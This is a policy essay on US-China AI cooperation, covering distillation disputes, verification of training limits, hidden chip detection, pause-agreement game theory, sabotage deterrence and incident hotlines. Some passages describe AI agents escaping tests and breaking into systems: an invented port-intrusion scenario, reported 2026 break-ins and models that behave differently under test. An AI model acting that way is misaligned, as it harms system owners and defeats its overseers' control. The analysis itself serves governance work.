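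The American and Chinese governments are closer on distillation than they appear. US agencies accept in their advisory that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, though AsiaOne reports that they made no concrete commitments. The two governments have no shared definition of theft. Distillation is not illegal, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use for customers do not bind the Chinese government.

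One possible rule would ban deception, such as opening false accounts to use a model whose owner has refused access. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reported that China has complained of a double standard because many American companies distil Chinese models. But DeepSeek's licence for its R1 model expressly allows distillation, so distilling R1 doesn't require a false account.

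The rule would still be hard to check, because an American developer can spot suspicious accounts but cannot see what a Chinese company trains on. China's willingness to comply would depend on how much its developers need to train on American models' answers. An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China would give up a great deal by complying.

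### What inspectors learn

A limit on development would require inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and that this transparency-security trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare.

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the size of training runs, and Chinese inspectors visit an American data centre.

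- If they only read the electricity meter, they learn that the chips are busy. They cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
- If they also measure traffic between the chips, they can often recognise training, which makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly. But the pattern may reveal how the company divides the work, which is a trade secret.
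- If they read the code and rerun part of the training, they can be fairly sure what the company did. They also learn how to do it themselves.

The United States might let inspectors read only the meter, while China might not trust an inspection that excluded the code. With an American lead of three to ten months, an inspection that saved Chinese developers four months of research could harm the United States more than the cheating it was meant to prevent. Inspectors would also see where the power and cooling systems are, which would help anyone planning to sabotage the site.

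Dual-use technology makes this trade-off worse. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) predicts that agreements will be hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy, both of which are true of AI.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with a similar problem in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately. Each country therefore let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists could calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened,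 without examining the bomb. A new protocol in 1990 let the host block electrical signals that might have revealed the weapon's design, and the treaty took effect that December.

The Open Skies Treaty limited aerial photographs in much the same way. It required certified cameras and limited their resolution to 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but too coarse for much technical detail. This protected secrets, but the parties still quarrelled over access. The United States left in 2020 after accusing Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and Russia left in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* still counts the treaty among those that made relations between East and West more stable.

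For AI, the closest equivalent to the cable would be a sealed device that reported only how much computation a cluster had used for training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes another option, in which an AI system reads a company's code and reports only violations. Both sides would have to trust that this system was competent, that nobody could trick it, and that the company had shown it all the code. Hidden training would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can register a 150-kiloton explosion, but a company can train a model in a building that nobody has declared.

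### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the checks in eight proposals for AI agreements. They think governments could track new chips, because so few factories make them, and control declared data centres, cutting off the power if necessary. Finding chips that a country has hidden is much harder, and the proposals cover it less.

| Check | What it detects | What it misses |
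|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking, from factory to data centre | new chips that never reach a declared site | chips sold before tracking began, and small thefts in transit |
| Data-centre inspection, with cameras and resident inspectors | forbidden work at a declared site | every undeclared site |
| Checks on computing use, such as rerunning part of a declared training run | false statements about what the chips did | chips outside the system, and perhaps older ones without built-in security |
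| Satellite images | large sites, from their cooling equipment | small or disguised sites |
| Whistleblowers | secret projects, including their purpose | projects with few staff, or very loyal ones |

Satellites work well for finding data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. Such a site draws ten megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, but the sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

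Sales records also help with verification. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100s in one place, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

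How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals cap the computation used to train a model, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the time needed to exceed each cap is roughly as follows.

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
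| 10²⁵ | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A limit of 10²⁷ is fairly easy to enforce because exceeding it would require a site large enough for satellites to find. A limit of 10²⁴ is harder to enforce because a cheater could exceed it in a month at a site that looks like a supermarket.

Chip checks are even less useful for limits on research. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms in two leading models took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. He therefore ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer them asylum for their families and a reward. The American financial regulator, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects.

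If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people an 18% chance. A project could manage with 20 people if AI agents did most of the research. Each person's chance of reporting could also be far below 1%, since the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people and remained secret for years.

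### Why checks weaken with time

A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites rates of improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in one to four years, and 1,000 hidden H100s could then train it in ten months. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would make cheating harder to detect.

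*Agreements Have a Clock* identifies another problem that arises even if both countries comply. In its main example, the United States and China pause AI development while the follower is six months behind. Both keep installing chips, so total computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that started later in the pause would have more chips and catch up sooner. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stood still. After two years, it would need less than six months, although the visible gap between their models had not changed.

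In this example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1 from a race, and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer in time. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is *q*, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*q*, which falls to the 2.5 from a mutual pause when *q* reaches about 32%. When the follower's catch-up time is shorter, inspectors have less time to detect cheating, so reaching that 32% costs more. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, because that is its gain from pausing instead of racing.

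| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If both countries also do the same amount of safety research and verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. A two-month delay in responding to a violation shortens the pause to 10.9 months.

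The dates depend on invented payoffs, and the paper does not present them as forecasts. The example may also exaggerate the danger of a secret advance. In the paper's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still loses the race to build the most advanced AI after the leader restarts. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for a cyberattack.

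In other ways the example is too optimistic. The cost of monitoring does not include the secrets that inspectors might learn. A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time would need monitoring that cost about 5.2 even at the start, far more than the pause is worth.

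The main conclusion is still persuasive, because it assumes only that computing power grows during the pause. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement would last 10.9 months instead of 18.9, so a cap on new chips should make it last longer. Slowing the follower also helps. Halving the growth of its research capacity raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader raises that time to 14.9. Distillation is one way a follower learns from a leader, so a rule against it might extend an agreement more than tighter chip controls would.

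### What happens after a violation

The simplest penalty for breaking an agreement is that the other side stops complying too. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and the United States responded by withholding information about its own forces. This penalty hurts a government only if it values what it loses. It suits exchanges of information, where each side can stop sharing as soon as the other does.

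The penalty for breaking a pause is a new race, and a government may doubt that its rival would start one. *Agreements Have a Clock* includes a more dangerous scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, a leader that catches its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and at the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement can then last only until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make a pause harder to enforce, even though it is also why governments want one.

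Exit clauses let a government leave a treaty openly, which is less dangerous for its rival than secret cheating. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that many earlier treaties allow withdrawal if “extraordinary events” threaten a country's supreme interests. New START required three months' notice, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Japan gave notice under the naval treaty in 1934 and was free of its limits at the end of 1936.

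Finke recommends a five-year AI agreement, with withdrawal on four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. The withdrawal clause is mainly meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. But a member could stockpile chips and design its next model before giving notice, which would leave its rivals with much less than four months' real warning. Finke also thinks reputation would be the main reason for great powers to comply, unless they could switch off each other's chips.

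### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if a state saw a rival approaching dominance through AI, it would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, with attacks on data centres. Each state would know this and refrain from seeking dominance. They call the result “Mutual Assured AI Malfunction”, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that the great powers are already in this position.

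Unlike a treaty, this threat requires no trust and no common definition of cheating. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a partial precedent. Around 2010 it destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. But Iran soon replaced them, and it had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

Sabotage would be a riskier way to enforce an AI agreement between the United States and China:

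- A state cannot sabotage a data centre it has not found, so the threat has the same blind spot as inspection.
- AI improves gradually, which leaves no obvious moment to attack. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might start a war over nothing.
- Copies of a model can survive the destruction of the machines that trained it.
- A missile attack on a data centre in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an act of war against a nuclear power.

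The threat could also undermine inspections, since a government that expects sabotage will not want foreigners to see its data centres.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that experts disagree greatly about how likely such preventive attacks are, and place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce the danger by convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It might do so through public commitments or by changing its AI systems to make such use difficult.

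Promises alone would probably not be enough to reassure rivals, because an aggressive government could make the same promises and break them once it had the advantage. A sincere government might also change its mind or lose an election. But Patell and Guest argue that rivals who are unsure whether AI can bring dominance may need only modest reassurance to decide not to attack.

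## Forms of cooperation, from warning channels to treaties

The easiest reassurance a government can offer is to describe how it already tests its own models. A treaty that lets in foreign inspectors is at the other extreme. The table lists six forms of cooperation, roughly in order of how much each side has to trust or check the other.

| Form | What a government promises | What it needs to check |
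|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | nothing | nothing |
| Exchange of test methods | to keep meeting | whether the methods work, which it can try at home |
| Incident channel | to warn and to answer | whether a warning is true |
| Shared standards | to run the same tests | the other side's results |
| Mutual limits | to hold back if the other does | the other side's conduct |
| Treaty with inspection | to hold back and admit inspectors | declared sites, and whether there are hidden ones |

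### How much to ask for

Sheehan argues for “AI safety in parallel”, in which each country reduces the risks for the sake of its own security, “regardless of what the other does”. The American and Chinese governments would exchange warnings about new threats and ways of testing for them, and treat any binding agreement as a bonus. Americans would not have to believe Chinese assurances. Sheehan thinks a long technical conversation usually reveals whether the other side has done any work on a risk it claims to take very seriously. He also thinks Americans could learn from China, which has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

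MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea that specialists from both governments should meet regularly to compare methods, with neither side adopting a safeguard in return for anything. Red lines might come later, once the two sides had regained some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander contrast this plan with two more ambitious proposals. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, agrees that the talks will not be arms control, but thinks they could set up a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. Chris McGuire wants agreements that would limit China's AI development somewhat, in return for "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities".

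McGuire's proposal most clearly requires both countries to give up capabilities, so it needs the most verification. Beijing would also be hard to persuade, because he would tighten chip controls at the same time. Triolo's plan combines forms of cooperation that need very different amounts of trust. The two governments could run a warning channel while disagreeing about almost everything. But a red line on model theft would start arguments over distillation, which might lead them to shut down the warning channel too.

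James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. “The short answer is no,” he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations, and suggested standards and guidelines instead. Less demanding forms of cooperation could supply some of that data, for example through a few years of incident reports in a common format.

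### Is self-interest enough?

If each country would make its AI safer regardless of what the other did, they would be in what Keohane calls harmony, and rivals might not need to cooperate. That depends on why a government is taking too few precautions.

Parallel action can correct a government's mistakes about risk. In the earlier example of AI accidents, neither government required a precaution that cost 10 and saved its own people only 8. If American test results persuaded Chinese officials that the precaution would really save 12 at home, they would require it, and the United States would be safer without having promised anything. But if 8 was the right figure, more information would not help, because Chinese officials would still not count American losses. Washington would have to offer something in return, such as taking the same precaution itself.

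It can also reduce fear. Sheehan points out that leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards will assume that it has none. In the stag hunt with a threshold of 50%, talks that raised a government's confidence that its rival will cooperate from 40% to 60% would lead it to cooperate too, though the same talks would have no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

For some harms, such as a terrorist getting help with a pathogen, self-interest and good information may be enough without a binding rule. The two countries still need to exchange information, because neither can find out alone how the other's private laboratories test their models. At the Brookings event, Sheehan suggested discussing how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build test environments that contain them. He described the best near-term outcome as "short of cooperation", though Keohane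 would still call it cooperation if either side changed its policy as a result. Parallel action fails when a government understands the danger and still prefers to run the risk, and Sheehan accepts that it may be insufficient.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official American and Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team of technical experts, while the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting was supposed to be about military AI but drifted into politics and trade. The channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

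Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described it differently. Bessent spoke of keeping models away from criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

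Trade negotiators then took over much of the work. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this has an advantage because the trade teams meet often and their channel is fairly stable, but they will probably steer the talks towards export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the talks.

On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi arrived in Washington three days later. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both announcements. The last two rows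 of the table add information from *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) and *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | “by November 2026” | “in November 2026” |
| What the channel covers | SI incidents | AI incidents |
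| The leaders' positions | Trump would leave AI “exactly where it is” and says China agrees | Xi wants AI “always under human control” |
| Topics for November | testing before release, human authority over major decisions | risks and benefits, with no further detail |

Trump dislikes the term “AI” and now uses “super intelligence” instead. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement kept “AI”. The difference could matter in a dispute, because researchers normally use “superintelligence” for systems far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in could say that no such system was involved. The White House fact sheet also does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence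 dialogue and incident channel*. She also quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not “drift toward global governance”.

Less is known about the November round. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the exchange. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump said they had not discussed exactly what superintelligence meant. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported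 that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. By 28 November, neither government had explained how their understanding on human control of military AI would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What would trigger a call

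Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as serious, or what a government should do after a warning. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok interviewed, would start by naming contacts, classifying incidents and agreeing on emergency procedures. He thinks the two sides can do this before they trust each other, as long as they accept that they share vulnerabilities.

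The government with the information also needs a reason to call. Suppose that a warning would do the United States 5 units of harm through embarrassment and exposed secrets, and that China would retaliate and do 100 units of harm if it mistook the incident for an attack. If the chance of that mistake is 10%, the expected harm from staying silent is 10 units, so the United States should call. If the chance is only 3%, perhaps because Chinese engineers are unlikely to notice anything, the expected harm falls to 3 units and the United States will be tempted to say nothing.

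The channel should therefore work best for incidents that look like attacks, and worst for quiet ones, such as an agent copying files. For these, the two governments could agree on a trigger that leaves less to the caller's judgement, such as any case in which an AI agent enters a computer in the other country without permission. Reporting failed attempts as well would produce far too many warnings.

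A more basic problem is that the governments may not know what has happened. People often suggest copying the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987 and which still exchange arms control notifications around the clock. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) notes that those governments were reporting on their own weapons, whereas private companies run the most advanced AI models. Some of the 2026 break-ins became public only because companies reported them. It concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. That is slightly too strong, since a company may volunteer a warning. But a hotline would not have helped OpenAI notice sooner that its agent had visited the Medicare portal.

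The channel as Bessent describes it would also miss some dangerous mistakes. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that wrongly indicated a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the case in September, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that it deserved far more attention than speculation about rogue AI. The US could not have warned China about an error it had not noticed. It could have asked China about the ship, but American officers might not have believed the answer.

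A military line would have suited that case better than a civilian one. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). With two lines, each side may wait for a call on a different one. An article in Lawfare suggests either a single hotline for civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. The second option would be quicker to arrange.

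### One incident, from detection to call

In this invented case, an American company is testing an AI agent that finds and repairs flaws in shipping software.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent escapes from the test and enters the scheduling system of a Chinese port that the navy also uses |
| 3 | Port engineers notice an intruder, and naval officers suspect the American military |
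| 9 | The company's monitoring software alerts its staff |
| 11 | Staff stop the agent but do not know whether it left copies elsewhere |
| 14 | The company's lawyers finish their review, and it tells the US government |
| 16 | An American duty officer sends a warning to Beijing |

The warning lists the systems the agent entered, the internet addresses it used, the times, its assigned task, and when staff stopped it. Chinese engineers can confirm where the intrusion came from by comparing the addresses and times with their own records, without inspecting anything in the United States. They cannot confirm that the intrusion was an accident, because American spies who had been caught could send the same message.

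Washington could make its account more convincing by sharing the agent's instructions, but the company might object that they reveal how it tests its models. The port's operators also need to know which flaw the agent used so they can fix it. If other Chinese systems have the same flaw, American intelligence agencies may prefer to keep it secret.

For 13 hours, Chinese officers believed they might be under attack. Faster communication between the two governments could have shortened that time by at most two hours. If the company had been required to report the first alert at hour 9, and the duty officer had sent a preliminary warning an hour later, Beijing would have heard six hours sooner.

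Early warnings are more likely to be wrong, however. If Washington first reports that the agent entered one system and Chinese engineers then find it in three, Beijing may conclude that Washington is lying. A false alarm could shut the port for a day, and after a few of these its managers might ignore a real warning. But if Washington waited for certainty and sent the message at hour 40, after China had publicly accused the United States, it would look like an excuse. At hour 10, the duty officer should probably send what is known, state clearly what is not, and promise an update at a fixed time.

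A similar incident could be much more dangerous if the agent reached a network that also carried nuclear communications. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which may include cyberattacks.

### Hotlines, rules at sea and unanswered calls

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent messages home through a telegraph company's messenger. According to Miller (2020), the crisis left policymakers preoccupied with controlling escalation. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in August 1963 and carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think.

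President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, he sent aircraft to the scene and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. Moscow might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. The warning about the Chinese port would serve the same purpose. *Call me maybe*, a review of hotlines written for a charitable foundation, found little empirical evidence of how well they work. Their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how the same crisis would have ended without one.

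The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 tried to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been harassing each other for years and sometimes colliding. The two navies agreed to keep a safe distance, to signal their manoeuvres, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships. Officers met regularly to go through complaints. The agreement did not limit the number of ships or weapons, so neither navy gave up strength. A captain could also see whether the other ship was following the rules.

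Governments could write similar rules for AI agents. These might require developers to isolate hacking tests from the public internet and to give each agent an identifier that a victim could use to find a contact at the company. The rules would cost very little and might prevent many calls. But they would be harder to enforce than rules at sea, because the victim of an intrusion cannot see the intruder. An escaped agent might also drop its identifier, and spies would never use one.

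The United States and China have also had hotlines, with poor results. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin. China had also suspended several military dialogues in August 2022 to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. American officials tend to think a hotline matters most when relations are worst, but Beijing has treated contact as something it can withdraw at such times.

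Using a warning channel routinely might help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Kyle Chan of Brookings has proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. Duty officers who had discussed a dozen minor break-ins would know each other's names and the format of a message. China could also let its duty officer confirm receipt of a warning without first consulting senior leaders. This would not commit Beijing to anything, but Washington would at least know that someone had read the message.

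### What wider bodies add

A direct line between Washington and Beijing would exclude most countries. The United Nations includes them, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel's 40 experts summarise evidence about AI outside the military field. They cannot inspect laboratories or issue orders, but their account of the risks, written by neither superpower, could narrow the differences in perception that Lewis considers an obstacle. American opposition makes a stronger UN role unlikely for now. Trump told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any “globalist scheme” to control AI, and his government has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

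Amodei made a more ambitious proposal to the UN Security Council that month. Countries would first agree on commitments they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify those commitments, and finally build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alert system, which seems easier because a government can act on a warning without the power to inspect the sender.

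Technical cooperation is furthest along in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, launched the network in November 2024. Members compare and develop methods for testing advanced models. China is not a member. MacCarthy and Schonander think the bilateral talks could eventually grow into a wider network of specialists, as long as it had no regulatory power.

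In July 2026 China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, according to Roytburg. Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partner countries, so Roytburg's figure may include China. The organisation appeals to developing countries that want access to AI as well as protection from it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures “must not become instruments of denial of technology”, presumably aiming at American chip controls. The organisation could spread safety practices to countries that use Chinese models, but it can do less about dangers in American laboratories.

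The safety institutes' network therefore does not include China, and the United States is not a member of China's organisation. A channel between the two governments would connect them but leave out every other country. Australia, for example, would not have learned any sooner about the agent in the Medicare portal. But if the two governments agreed on a standard form for reporting incidents, they could publish it, and Australia could ask American companies to use the same form when reporting incidents to it.
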